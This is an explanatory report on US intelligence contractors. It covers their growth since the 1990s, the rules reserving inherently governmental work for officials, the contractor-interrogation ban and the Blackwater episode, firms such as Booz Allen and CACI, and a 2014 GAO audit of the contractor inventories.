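# Private contractors in US intelligence work and the gaps in their accountability

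## What intelligence contractors are and how agencies came to rely on them

Intelligence contractors are private companies that work for US spy agencies, and the people those companies employ. Some build satellites or write software. Others send staff to agency offices, where they work beside officials and help collect and analyze secret information. In the 2000s, some contract staff also interrogated prisoners. Agencies have relied on contractors much more heavily since the 1990s, and critics have long worried that contractors are held less accountable than government employees when intelligence work goes wrong. This is true in some respects, but in others government employees are better protected.

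### The basic terms

Contractors sell to the intelligence community, the group of US agencies and offices that do intelligence work. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The group also includes the Defense Intelligence Agency; the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with maps and imagery; and the intelligence arms of the armed services, the FBI and several civilian departments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the community and sets common policy, including on contractors.

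Under a government contract, an agency pays a company for goods or services. The company hires the workers, pays them and can fire them. The agency's contract is with the company, even when the workers spend every day in the agency's building.

Many contractors work alongside intelligence employees and do similar technical, managerial or administrative work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) calls them core contract personnel. *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report, gives ODNI's definition, which excludes people who make a product such as a satellite, as well as cooks and janitors. For several years the definition also described core contract personnel as "functionally indistinguishable" from the government staff whose mission they supported. They are the contractors most directly comparable to government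 employees, since the two may have the same duties and differ mainly in who pays them.

A person or firm is accountable when someone else can find out what they did, judge it and impose a consequence. An official who uncovers an abuse but cannot punish anyone for it provides only part of this accountability, and secrecy makes it hard even to uncover abuses.

Intelligence employees and contractors can be held accountable in several ways. An agency can reprimand, demote or dismiss its own employees, but for contract staff those powers belong to the company. Prosecutors can charge an employee or a contract worker with a crime if a US court has jurisdiction over the act and the place. Injured people can sue for damages, though the government and private firms have different defenses. Contract penalties apply only to contractors. An agency can refuse to pay certain costs, end the contract, or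 seek debarment, which formally bars a firm from receiving new federal contracts for a set time. The intelligence committees of Congress and the inspectors general (watchdog offices inside the agencies) can examine what both employees and contractors do.

### From building spy planes to staffing offices

Private firms supplied US intelligence throughout the Cold War. Lockheed, for example, built the U-2 spy plane for the CIA. Most of the people on a project like that would not be core contract personnel under ODNI's present definition, because they were producing equipment. Agencies later began to buy labor as well, and to place contract workers in their own offices.

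*The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism*, an academic history of the subject, traces the ideas behind that change to the privatization movement of the 1980s, which had little to do with espionage. President Ronald Reagan wanted a smaller government, and Circular A-76, a White House budget directive, gave agencies a procedure for separating "commercial" activities, which a company might take over, from "inherently governmental" ones, which had to stay in government. It also gave them a way to compare public and private efficiency. Agencies resisted giving up work, and the results were modest at first.

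Events in the 1990s did more to make agencies rely on contractors. The Cold War had ended, and the Clinton administration set out to make government leaner. Vice President Al Gore eventually announced that the federal workforce had shrunk by 377,000. Intelligence agencies were cut too. Ronald Sanders, a former chief human capital officer at ODNI, later described the community as "decimated" and said that some agencies had lost as much as 40 percent of their capability. The Congressional Research Service notes that retirements and hiring limits made the losses worse while agencies were being encouraged to outsource as much as they could.

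Agencies also turned to contractors because commercial firms had begun to sell satellite imagery and information systems that were better or cheaper than what the government could make itself. In 1997 the agency then responsible for imagery and mapping adopted a policy of using proven commercial capability. Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA, told Congress in 2002 that his agency had spent nearly three years shifting toward "a greater reliance on American industry." Contractors had also followed the Army abroad. One company, ManTech, supported Army intelligence in the 1991 Gulf War and later in the Balkans.

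Intelligence agencies already relied on contractors when the attacks of September 11, 2001 took place. Congress then voted large sums for intelligence, and agencies suddenly needed analysts, linguists and technicians, whom they had stopped recruiting years before. Training new officers takes time, but contracts let agencies spend the money at once. Both the agencies and the contracting market grew.

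Some writers have suggested that officials turned to companies to get around the normal channels of accountability or to serve private interests. *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism* accepts that this may have happened in particular cases but doubts that it explains growth on such a scale. It attributes the growth instead to a real shortage of staff in the agencies, which earlier government decisions had helped to create. If that is right, officials were trying to fill jobs and left the contractors' legal position to be sorted out later, and most of the resulting gaps in accountability were not the purpose of contracting. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general plan to escape scrutiny.

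### How much of the work contractors do

There are three well-known measures of the scale of intelligence contracting. People often quote them together, as if they were readings of one gauge.

The largest figure for agencies' reliance on contractors is a share of spending. A slide presentation from 2006 or 2007, apparently by ODNI's senior procurement executive, suggested that contracts might account for 70 percent of the intelligence budget. That share covers everything agencies buy under contract, including rocket launches and computer systems as well as analysts' time. There is little public explanation of how it was calculated.

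ODNI's official figure measures contractors as a share of personnel. After ODNI's first inventory of core contract personnel, which began in 2006, a senior ODNI official told journalists that contractors made up 27 percent of the workforce in fiscal year 2007. The workforce also included about 100,000 government employees, both civilian and military, which implies about 37,000 core contract personnel. The inventory covered the National Intelligence Program, which excludes programs that the military departments run solely for tactical operations. It also deliberately excluded workers such as factory engineers and cafeteria staff.

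Both figures could be accurate. An agency with a budget of $100 million a year might spend $30 million on its own staff and running costs, $60 million on a contract for a satellite, and $10 million on contract analysts. Contracts would then take 70 percent of its budget, yet the contract analysts might be a quarter of the people in its offices. Anyone who read the 70 percent as a share of the workforce would greatly overestimate how much of the agency's analysis contractors did.

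The Washington Post counted firms in its 2010 tally, so a consultancy with a handful of cleared employees counted the same as a corporation with tens of thousands. If two large contractors merge, the count falls by one even though the same people are doing the same work. A count of firms shows how widely the government has spread its secret work, which matters to anyone trying to supervise it, but you can't use it to work out the number of people or the amount of money involved without much more information about each company.

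For accountability the share of people is the most useful of these, because it concerns those who do staff-like work, and because ODNI also published what they did:

| Work that core contract personnel supported, fiscal year 2007 | Share |
|---|---|
| Collection and operations | 27% |
| Information technology | 22% |
| Analysis and production | 19% |
| Management and administrative support | 19% |
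| Processing, exploitation, research and development | 9% |
| Mission management | 4% |

Nearly half of core contract personnel supported intelligence gathering or analysis, the work most people think of as spying. About 73 percent worked on agency premises, and 81 percent were in the Washington-Baltimore area.

These numbers are old, and auditors later found the official inventories too inconsistent to rely on. In 2014 ODNI's second-ranking official told a Senate committee that agencies were rebalancing toward fewer core contractors. A year later the Congressional Research Service reported that the outcome was unknown.

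### Booz Allen Hamilton and CACI

The companies themselves publish fresher figures, because investors demand them. Two firms come up repeatedly in the history of intelligence contracting.

Booz Allen Hamilton, of McLean, Virginia, is more than 112 years old and was a general management consultancy for much of that time. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) dates its transformation to the years after September 2001, when it moved into sensitive national security work, including cyber operations and counterterrorism centers. In 2008 it spun off its global commercial business to concentrate on government. It now has about 31,500 employees, about 77 percent of whom report holding security clearances. It names the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among its customers and describes itself as the federal government's largest AI provider, with roughly 400 active AI projects. Edward Snowden was working for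 Booz Allen at the NSA when he took the classified material that newspapers published in 2013.

Booz Allen Hamilton's revenue in the year to March 2026 was $11.2 billion, about 98 percent of it from US government contracts. Intelligence customers paid $1.9 billion of that, or 17 percent. Total revenue fell from $12 billion the year before because civil and commercial customers spent less, while intelligence revenue rose slightly. In the company's latest quarter, to September 2026, revenue was $2.78 billion, according to Ryder (2026) in *Booz Allen Hamilton (NYSE:BAH) Posts Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.28 EPS*.

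Employees of CACI International, of Reston, Virginia, worked as interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The company's revenue rose 10.9 percent to $9.6 billion in the year to June 2026 (Edwards, *CACI Posts Double-Digit Growth in Q4, Full FY 2026 Revenues*, 2026), and it took in another $2.47 billion in the quarter to September (24/7 Wall St., *CACI International tops EPS expectations as EBITDA margin expands to 13.3%*, 2026). Much of this money comes from work unrelated to intelligence, such as running personnel and accounting systems for the armed forces.

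CACI discloses the value of its intelligence contracts but little about what its staff do under them. In an April earnings release, CACI (2026) reported that it had 27,000 staff and announced an extension worth up to $371 million for "an intelligence community customer," which it did not name. It also reported the $2.6 billion purchase of ARKA Group, whose sensors and AI-based software produce intelligence from imagery. In the following quarter, according to Edwards, the company won more than $236 million in new classified contracts and other national security work.

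In August 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave seven companies, including Booz Allen and CACI, contracts worth about $34.1 million in total under a program for analytical and collection support. Jamison (2026), in *NGA Awards Mojave Bridge Contracts to 7 Incumbents*, explains that these were sole-source "bridge" contracts, awarded without competition. The seven firms were already doing the work, and the agency wanted it to continue until January 2027 while it chose among bidders for a successor program. The sum is small, but the awards suggest how contract work that an agency could in principle end at any time becomes difficult to interrupt.

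### The case for contractors

Defenders of contracting usually cite flexibility first. "You can expand and contract more readily using contract personnel," ODNI's head of human capital said in 2008. On this view, the aim was to keep a stable core of civilian and military staff and bring in contractors for a temporary surge or for expertise the government lacked. An agency that needs forty speakers of a language for eighteen months, for example, should not have to hire them permanently.

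A related argument for using contractors is speed, which even critics grant. *Profit Over Protection* (2025), a student essay in Small Wars Journal that is hostile to the present system, accepts that clearances and bureaucracy made government hiring slow after 2001 and that companies could supply people sooner. Contract law helps by allowing umbrella agreements, which agencies often use to fix job categories and rates in advance and then place orders as needs arise. Booz Allen Hamilton, which earns about 84 percent of its revenue through such orders, says it usually takes less than a month to go from recognizing a need to placing an order.

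Agencies also hire contractors for scarce skills. A specialist in some narrow branch of signals processing may not want a government career or salary, and an agency may need that person for only one project. ODNI's list of acceptable reasons for using core contract personnel includes unique expertise and the need to preserve knowledge when an agency loses its own essential staff.

The 2007 inventory allows a rough test of these arguments, because ODNI recorded why agencies were using the people it counted.

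| Reason for using core contract personnel, fiscal year 2007 | Share |
|---|---|
| Unique expertise | 56% |
| Too little funding for government staff to do the work | 11% |
| More cost-effective than government staff | about 10% |
| Uncertain funding | about 8% |
| Surge in demand | 5% |
| Project that would not recur | 3% |
| Not explained to journalists | 7% |

Surges and one-time projects, the standard reasons for hiring temporary help, account for 8 percent. Adding uncertain funding, another reason to want flexible staffing, brings the total to only 16 percent. The main reason given is expertise. These are the agencies' own labels, however, and "unique expertise" is easy to claim. The label also doesn't explain why the government lacked the expertise. After a decade in which some agencies lost up to 40 percent of their capability, they were probably using contractors partly to replace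 what they had lost.

The strongest defense of using contractors may be that the agencies could not have done the work after 2001 without them, and many experts think this is still the case. Little in the history contradicts it. This supports having contractors, but it does not settle how many of them should be in permanent, staff-like jobs.

### Whether contractors cost more than employees

Supporters of privatization expected it to save money because companies would compete on price and the government would not owe lifetime health and pension benefits to the people who did the work. The Senate intelligence committee, however, raised concerns about the cost of contractors relative to government personnel. At a 2011 hearing, Senator Daniel Akaka objected to "the high cost of IC [intelligence community] contractors."

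In the inventory, agencies gave cost-effectiveness as the reason for using only about a tenth of their core contract personnel. The others did not necessarily cost more, since an agency may hire a contractor for expertise and also save money. But a claim that the system as a whole saves money goes beyond the reasons the agencies gave.

A fair comparison of what government employees and contractors cost has to count the employees' health insurance, pension and training as well as their salary. For a contractor, the agency pays a rate that covers the worker's wages and benefits plus the company's overhead and profit. At CACI, for example, out of every $100 of revenue in the quarter to March 2026, about $66 went on the direct costs of the work, $22 went on indirect and selling expenses, and $10 was operating profit. Those figures are averages across the whole company, including its products,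 so they are not the markup on an analyst. Government has overheads too, but when contract staff work on agency premises, as most core contract personnel did in 2007, the agency may be providing their office while also paying a share of the cost of the company's headquarters.

Length of service matters at least as much. For a two-year task, a contractor at a high rate can be cheaper than an employee whom the government must train and perhaps keep for thirty years. If the task is renewed for fifteen years, the agency loses most of that advantage and is paying a premium for flexibility it never used.

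How contractors are paid affects their incentives. About 59 percent of Booz Allen's revenue in its last fiscal year came from contracts that reimburse the company's costs, 22 percent from contracts that pay for hours and materials, and the remaining 19 percent from fixed-price contracts. An essay in Small Wars Journal argues that some intelligence contracts reward firms for headcount rather than results, and that the government spends millions more than it needs to. The incentive is plausible wherever payment depends on hours worked, but the essay does not calculate the excess, so it is weak evidence of how much the government overspends.

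Auditors who examined the civilian intelligence agencies' contractor inventories found the cost figures inaccurate or inconsistent. Since 2011, the law has required each agency to estimate the number and cost of its core contract personnel every year, report similar information about its own employees, and justify both. These assessments go to the intelligence committees with the President's budget, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they do not appear to be public.

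## Which work is reserved for government employees

Federal rules reserve some work, known as inherently governmental functions, for government employees, so an agency may not contract it out even to save money or gain flexibility. The reasoning is that decisions that use the government's power should come from officials who answer to the President and must obey the laws on federal employees' conduct.

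The definition of an inherently governmental function comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act), which made agencies list the activities that companies could perform. Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, bans contracting out these functions. The fullest guidance is *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It adopts the FAIR Act definition and adds tests and examples. The procurement office at first mistakenly addressed the letter only to civilian agencies. A correction, reproduced in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012), made clear that the letter also applies to defense agencies, which include the NSA and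 several other large intelligence agencies.

### The definition and its two tests

Under the FAIR Act, a function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. That wording is nearly circular, but the act specifies that this includes work requiring discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making government decisions. Examples include binding the United States to act, advancing its interests by military or diplomatic means, directing federal employees, and significantly affecting "the life, liberty, or property of private persons." The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials, advising them, and providing routine services such as mail and cafeterias.

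Intelligence agencies mostly gather information and give advice. Read literally, the definition of an inherently governmental function would let a contractor collect and analyze almost anything, as long as someone in government decided what to do about it. About 30,000 people sent the Office of Federal Procurement Policy a form letter asking it, among other things, to reserve all intelligence activities for government employees. The office added combat and some kinds of armed security to its list of inherently governmental functions. For intelligence, it kept only an item already in the purchasing rules, "the direction and control of intelligence and counter-intelligence operations."

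When a function is not on the list, the agency applies two tests, and meeting either one makes the function inherently governmental. The nature-of-the-function test covers functions that exercise the sovereign powers of the United States. Arresting a person, sentencing a convict to prison and representing the country in an intergovernmental body qualify, however little discretion they involve. The office conceded that the value of this test "may be limited."

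The discretion test applies when the person doing the work commits the government to one of two or more available courses of action. A contractor may still make such choices if the agency's instructions specify the range of acceptable decisions and subject those decisions to meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval where necessary. For example, a contractor may decide which of a thousand intercepted messages to translate first if the agency has ranked the subjects by importance and a government supervisor checks the queue and can reorder it. A contractor who makes up the ranking without any review is deciding what the agency will learn in time to act on.

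Some commenters wanted a third test, which would reserve work for government employees if contractors would be so hard to control that using them created serious risks. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy rejected it, expecting it to cause confusion and cover much the same functions as the other two. That overlap seems doubtful for secret work. Running a computer network doesn't commit the government to anything, but an administrator who can copy everything on the network is a serious risk and hard to supervise.

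### Closely associated and critical functions

Contractors may do work that does not meet the definition, but the policy letter identifies two overlapping categories of such work that require extra care. People often confuse the two.

| Category | Who may do the work | What the agency must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently governmental | Government employees only | Any performance by contractors |
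| Closely associated | Either, after special consideration of employees | A contractor's work steering or displacing an official's decision |
| Critical | Either, if the agency keeps enough capability of its own | The agency losing control of its mission |

Functions closely associated with those reserved for government employees include drafting policy papers, evaluating bids for an official who will choose among them, and giving officials legal advice. An agency that contracts out such work must assign enough qualified employees to oversee it, limit the contractor's discretion and deal with conflicts of interest. It must also clearly identify contractors and their work wherever Congress or the public might mistake them for government employees or government work.

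Whether a function is critical depends on the agency, so the Office of Federal Procurement Policy declined to list examples for the whole government. Asking what would happen if the contractor defaulted can help an agency decide. If one company's engineers are the only people who understand the software that controls a satellite, the agency could not carry on without them, even if their work involves no official decisions. The agency would need enough expertise of its own to manage the company and, if necessary, replace it.

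The office also advises agencies to classify individual tasks instead of whole functions. In a purchase, for example, awarding the contract is inherently governmental, preparing the technical evaluation is closely associated with inherently governmental work, and checking that the papers are in the file falls in neither category.

ODNI also has its own 2009 directive, which forbids core contract personnel from performing inherently governmental activities. In 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, ODNI had acknowledged that some contractors' work might be "borderline 'inherently governmental.'" OMB had asked it to study the matter, but the outcome is unknown. In 2014 ODNI's second-ranking official assured senators that core contractors "don't make decisions on priorities, strategic direction or commitment of resources." That assurance covers less than the FAIR Act, which includes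 decisions affecting a private person's life or liberty, and these can be made without setting priorities or committing significant resources.

### What the rewrite of the purchasing rules changed

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR. OMB's *Overhauling the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) explains that a provision should stay only if a statute requires it or it is otherwise necessary, for example to protect national security. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the rulebook, released its new version of Part 7 on August 15, 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe.

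The new text in *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban, the list of reserved functions, OMB's power to review agencies' decisions, and the requirement that an agency determine in writing that none of the work in a proposed service contract is inherently governmental. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025) compares the old and new texts line by line and shows that most of the edits to subpart 7.5 affect only its wording. One edit that may matter slightly changes the warning that some permitted services could come close to being inherently governmental. The old text listed the nature of the work, how the contractor did it, and how the government managed it as possible reasons. The new text mentions only the contractor's or government's "approach."

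The FAR Council cut subpart 7.3, which contained rules for competitions between agencies and companies under Circular A-76. It explained in its proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), that Congress had blocked those competitions since 2008. Removing the rules therefore changes little in practice.

The rewrite also left the purchasing rules out of line with the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's letter, although the office said in 2011 that it would work to align them. The list in *FAR Overhaul* still omits combat, and subpart 7.5 contains neither the nature-of-the-function test nor the discretion test. An official who reads only that subpart will miss parts of the rule that appear in the letter.

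Virtually all agencies have adopted the new text through temporary departures from the official regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed to make the rewrite permanent and to move the rules on inherently governmental functions to subpart 37.3, among the rules on service contracts. It described its changes to that part as not substantive and took comments until July 23. The proposals would also require officials to review the rules at least every four years, with public input (OMB 2026). These reviews could reopen any part of the ban that rests on regulation instead of statute.

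OMB does not appear to have withdrawn Policy Letter 11-01, but the rewritten subpart 7.5 doesn't mention it, so agencies have to know to look for it.

### Drafting assessments and choosing surveillance targets

A contract analyst may draft an assessment of a foreign missile program for a government official to sign, because the definition of work reserved for government employees normally excludes providing information and advice. Whether the arrangement stays proper depends largely on the official. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warned against contractor work "so close to a final agency product" that it preempts the official's judgment. It also ruled out a "rubber stamp," where the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot consider alternatives.

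The same draft could therefore be proper if it went to an official who knew the missile program and had a week to question it, but improper if the official had no background in the program and only ten minutes. The contract might be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell them apart by reading it alone.

Selecting a surveillance target is closer to the line, because it is part of directing an intelligence operation and can affect a private person's liberty. An agency can have officials set the criteria and approve each target while contractors search records and propose names. But if the contractor proposes 200 names a day and a single official approves them all, that official has formally selected every target and may have examined almost none. The policy letter directs agencies to consider whether time pressure will limit their power of final approval. If it will, the agency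 may be able to keep control only by having its own employees do the work.

### The restriction on contract interrogators

Interrogation does not appear in the policy letter's lists or in those in subpart 7.5. An interrogator gathers information, which suggests that a contractor may do the job. But the person being questioned is in custody, and custody is an exercise of sovereign power. Under the lists, arrest-like powers are governmental, but contractors may provide prisoner detention and transport, so the lists don't settle whether custody makes interrogation governmental work.

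The discretion test gives a better reason for keeping interrogation in government. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy observed that security work in a volatile place may be inherently governmental if the responsible official cannot foresee what will happen or specify acceptable conduct in advance. Interrogation can raise the same problem, because a manual can forbid particular techniques, but the interrogator still decides from minute to minute how hard to press a frightened or silent prisoner, often with no supervisor present.

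After the abuses at Abu Ghraib, where CACI employees had worked as interrogators, Congress declared in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2009 that interrogating detainees was inherently governmental. That statement was nonbinding, but section 1038 of the following year's act prohibits contractor personnel from interrogating prisoners who are in the Defense Department's custody, under its effective control, or held in its facilities in connection with hostilities.

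Contractors may still work as interpreters, report writers and technicians, and may train or advise interrogators. They must follow the same rules as government personnel in those jobs, and qualified Defense Department staff must be available to oversee them. The Secretary of Defense can waive the prohibition for 60 days if he or she finds this vital to national security, and can renew the waiver for another 30 days. The Secretary must notify Congress of a waiver.

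This is a much firmer rule than the general definition, because it names the task and doesn't depend on how closely an official is watching. But it applies only to prisoners in Defense Department custody, so it would not cover one whom the CIA held on its own, outside a military facility. It also lets a contractor advise the interrogator, who may then do little more than read out the contractor's questions.

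### The CIA and Blackwater

Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times in August 2009 that the CIA had hired contractors from Blackwater, a private security company, in 2004 for a secret program to find and kill al-Qaeda leaders. Blackwater executives helped with planning, training and surveillance. The program cost several million dollars but did not capture or kill anyone. It was unclear whether the CIA meant the contractors to kill anyone themselves or only to prepare others to do it.

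That difference matters under the FAIR Act definition. Instructors can teach surveillance without making government decisions, but choosing whom to kill, or carrying out the killing, plainly affects a private person's life and uses about the most extreme power a state has. It is hard to read the definition as allowing a company to do either. The policy letter did not yet exist in 2004, but the purchasing rules already reserved the direction and control of intelligence operations for the government.

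Subpart 7.5 does not apply, however, to personal services contracts that an agency issues under statutory authority. The government directly supervises workers under these contracts, as it does employees, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they may perform inherently governmental activities. ODNI told Congress in 2014 that the intelligence community used very few of these contracts, for limited periods and with high-level approval.

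Mazzetti reported that the CIA had made individual agreements with Blackwater's top executives, including its founder, Erik Prince, but had no formal contract with the company for this program. If those agreements were personal services contracts with the necessary authority, the ban in subpart 7.5 would not have applied to them, but the public accounts don't settle whether they were. The exception makes sense where the government supervises the worker as it would its own employees, but it may also exempt the most sensitive jobs, which the ban seems most obviously to cover.

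### Whether an official's signature is enough

Most contracting of sensitive work rests on the idea that a decision remains governmental as long as an official makes it. Senior officials routinely sign papers that other people wrote, and an agency that could accept no outside drafts or recommendations would lose much of its access to expertise. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy cited this loss when it refused to reserve closely associated functions for employees. In its view, a contractor may develop options or carry out a decision if an official chooses the overall course and can override the contractor. When an official has signed, Congress or an inspector general also knows whom to question.

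Critics reply that whoever frames the options largely makes the decision. For example, a contractor might study how to monitor a militant group and offer an agency three plans: more sensors, more analysts, or both. An official could choose freely among them without considering whether to stop monitoring the group. Even an honest contractor might omit that option because it answered the question in terms of what it knows how to supply.

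The rules partly reflect this objection. Only government employees may draft testimony to Congress and replies to government auditors, even though an official will approve the final text. This restriction would be unnecessary if an official's approval were always enough.

Government analysts also frame options, and a busy official may depend on them as heavily as on contractors. But the agency can discipline its own analysts, and it doesn't earn more when the official picks the larger program. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warned that contractors may have motives other than the public interest, and that an agency may not be able to control them the way it controls its own staff.

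An official's signature on a contractor's work shows government control only to the extent that the official was able to refuse to sign. In the 2007 inventory, agencies said they used more than half of their core contract personnel for unique expertise, which ODNI defines, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, as expertise "not otherwise available" from government staff. If that is accurate, agencies were using most of these people where their own officials would find it hardest to check the work. This doesn't prove that officials were signing blindly, since an intelligent generalist can still catch weak reasoning and an agency can ask for a second opinion, but it does make a signature alone poor evidence of government control.

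### Who can enforce the line

The agency that wants the contract is also the main enforcer of the limits on contracting. Its head, or an official the head designates, determines in writing that the work is not inherently governmental. If the contracting officer disagrees, *FAR Overhaul* leaves them to resolve the dispute under the agency's own procedures. OMB can review and change the agency's decision, but it first has to learn about the work, which may be classified.

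If an agency finds a contractor doing work reserved for government employees, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy instructs it, in a policy letter, to correct the problem promptly. Closer supervision may be enough. Otherwise the agency should bring the work back into government, if possible by ending that part of the contract or declining to extend it. The letter sets no penalty for the company or for the official who approved the arrangement. Congress can apply more pressure through hearings, budgets and specific bans like the one on contract interrogators. Auditors can check whether agencies have the necessary procedures, and in 2014 they found that several intelligence agencies had not fully developed them.

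Courts have done little to enforce these rules. The policy letter expressly creates no right enforceable against the government. Subpart 7.5 has more legal force because it is a regulation, but the companies entitled to challenge a contract award are bidders, who usually want the work themselves. A detainee or surveillance target would struggle to challenge an award because they have no commercial stake in it. Judges have sometimes considered in constitutional cases whether a function is inherently governmental. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), a ruling that it is would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out. There is no well-known case in which a US court has halted an intelligence contract because the work was reserved for government employees.

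## How agencies count, supervise and penalize contractors

Courts rarely enforce the limits on contracting, so the officials who manage a contract have most of the control over the contractor. They have considerable power over the company but much less over the people it sends.

### Supervision through a contract

Under a rule in the Federal Register (1995), only contracting officers may enter into and sign contracts on the government's behalf. They can also change a contract's terms or end it. But a contracting officer may know little about the work itself, such as intercepting radio signals, so the agency also appoints a technical representative, usually from the office that needs the work. This person develops the requirements, assesses the contractor's performance and reports problems to the contracting officer.

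Neither official is the contract worker's boss. Under the older text of *Subpart 37.1* of the federal purchasing rulebook, an ordinary contract can become a personal services contract if a government official has "relatively continuous supervision and control" over the company's staff. Personal services contracts must be authorized by statute. This rule protects competitive hiring, which an agency could otherwise avoid by asking a company to hire the agency's favored candidates. The rewritten rulebook still prohibits agencies from making contract staff look like government employees unless a statute allows it.

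This is awkward in an office where employees and contractors sit side by side. Suppose an analyst keeps circulating reports without checking her sources. If she were an employee, her section chief could reprimand her, mark down her appraisal or begin to dismiss her. If she works for a company, the chief can reject the reports and complain to the technical representative, who can take the matter to the contracting officer. The contracting officer can then ask the company to correct the problem or replace her. The company decides whether she loses any pay, and it might move her to a contract at another agency that doesn't know about the complaint.

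The agency controls a contract analyst's access. It can take away her badge and computer account, or question the security clearance she needs to do classified work for anyone. A company will often remove a worker as soon as the agency asks, whereas in much of the government an employee facing dismissal has a right to notice and a chance to reply. So the contract analyst may have less job security than the government employee at the next desk. But the agency lacks the range of smaller penalties that managers use every day.

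Supervision also takes trained people, and the Congressional Research Service collected several warnings that intelligence agencies had too few. A 2007 presentation, apparently by ODNI's senior procurement executive, described the staff who manage contracts as an "Insufficient, Inexperienced Workforce." Auditors for the Senate intelligence committee, who began work in 2008, agreed and raised serious concerns about contractors' own role in overseeing purchases. ODNI's inspector general found that the office's technical representatives might not receive enough training in service contracts, which agencies use to obtain core contract personnel. In 2014 ODNI's second-ranking official suggested the office might be unable to keep enough contracting officers and contract lawyers. These warnings are old, and none identifies a particular contract that went wrong for lack of a supervisor. But several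 came from the agencies' own officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### The 2014 audit of the contractor inventory

ODNI has compiled its inventory of core contract personnel every year since fiscal year 2007, after Congress complained that intelligence agencies relied too heavily on contractors and could not say how many they had. The best public evidence on the inventory's quality is *Civilian Intelligence Community*, a January 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

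The audit covered the eight civilian members of the intelligence community: the CIA, ODNI, the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office, and the intelligence offices of the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury. It left out the NSA and the other military agencies. GAO had planned to start with fiscal year 2007 but could not assess the first three years, partly because officials could not find what their agencies had submitted. It instead reviewed fiscal years 2010 and 2011, comparing 287 inventory records, which represented 222 contracts or purchase orders, with invoices, statements of work and other documents.

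| What agencies reported | What GAO found in the 287 records |
|---|---|
| Number of contract staff | 37% lacked complete or readily available documentation |
| Money committed during the year | About 62% had support; 21% were wrong by more than a tenth; 17% lacked complete documentation |
| Reason for using contractors | About 40% lacked support |
| Main type of work | Almost all had support, but at least 128 did not reflect the full range of services |

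The headcounts also depended on how agencies calculated them, a problem that better filing would not have solved. Agencies express headcounts in full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. Some agencies estimated this number from the hours they expected a contractor to work, and others calculated it from the hours the contractor billed. Other methods were to count the people present on a chosen day and add the approved vacancies, or to work backward from spending and average hourly rates. For one contract, the billed hours came to 16 full-time equivalents, while the estimate at the time of award would have been 27, almost 70 percent higher.

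Two agencies also left out contracts that were no longer active on the day they reported. ODNI allowed large agencies to report a snapshot taken on September 30, the last day of the government's fiscal year. A contract under which fifty analysts worked from October to August could therefore be missing from that year's inventory.

ODNI nevertheless used the inventory to measure progress, telling Congress that the number of core contract personnel at the civilian agencies had fallen by about 30 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2011. GAO attributed a significant part of this drop to changes in definitions and improvements in data systems. Officials at one agency, for example, said they had stopped reporting their computer help desk contractors because ODNI had revised its guidance. ODNI objected that the real reduction might have been even larger, since the first inventory may have missed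 people. GAO rightly took this as further evidence that the figures could not be used to establish a trend. Missing people in the early years would make the reported drop too small, while narrowing the definition later would make it too large, and nobody had measured either effect.

### Why agencies said they needed contractors

The overall figure of 40 percent understates the problems with the reasons agencies gave. On ODNI's form, an agency could choose one of eight reasons. For about 45 percent of the records, agencies chose "specified service," meaning they were buying a service in an indefinite quantity. This describes the purchase but does not explain why a contractor should do the work, and almost any service contract would support it. GAO could not confirm the stated reason for about 73 percent of the other 156 records.

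Agencies cited unique expertise in 102 records. In 81 of these, GAO found no evidence in the contract documents that the work required expertise the government lacked. Some of the ODNI contracts with this label were for conducting workshops, producing financial statements and managing programs.

Expertise is the main official justification for using core contract personnel. Agencies cited it for 56 percent of them in the 2007 inventory, and ODNI told Congress the figure was 57 percent for fiscal year 2011. A contract file may fail to mention a skill that really was scarce, so GAO's finding doesn't prove that the true share was lower. But officials admitted that choosing a reason was subjective and that several reasons could apply to one contract. Officials at one agency had chosen "specified service" for every contract, although they also told GAO that they needed contractors because of budgets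 and restrictions on hiring. If other agencies did the same, the inventory probably understates how often agencies used contractors because they could not hire employees.

ODNI's reports to Congress also classified contractors' work by budget category, which shows where the money came from, even though the inventory recorded the main type of work under each contract fairly reliably. GAO found that the "collection and operations" category included contracts for administration, information technology and help with policy. The breakdown that ODNI gave journalists for 2007 used similar categories, so it may overstate the share of contract staff whose work was close to spying.

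### How far the audit's findings reach

GAO warned that its percentages do not apply to the eight agencies' inventories as a whole. Two agencies removed some records before GAO drew its sample. Several then worked with GAO to replace selected records that were sensitive or whose documents the agency could not readily find. Replacing records with missing documents probably made the agencies look better, since GAO was testing for missing documents, among other things. The effect of removing sensitive records is harder to guess.

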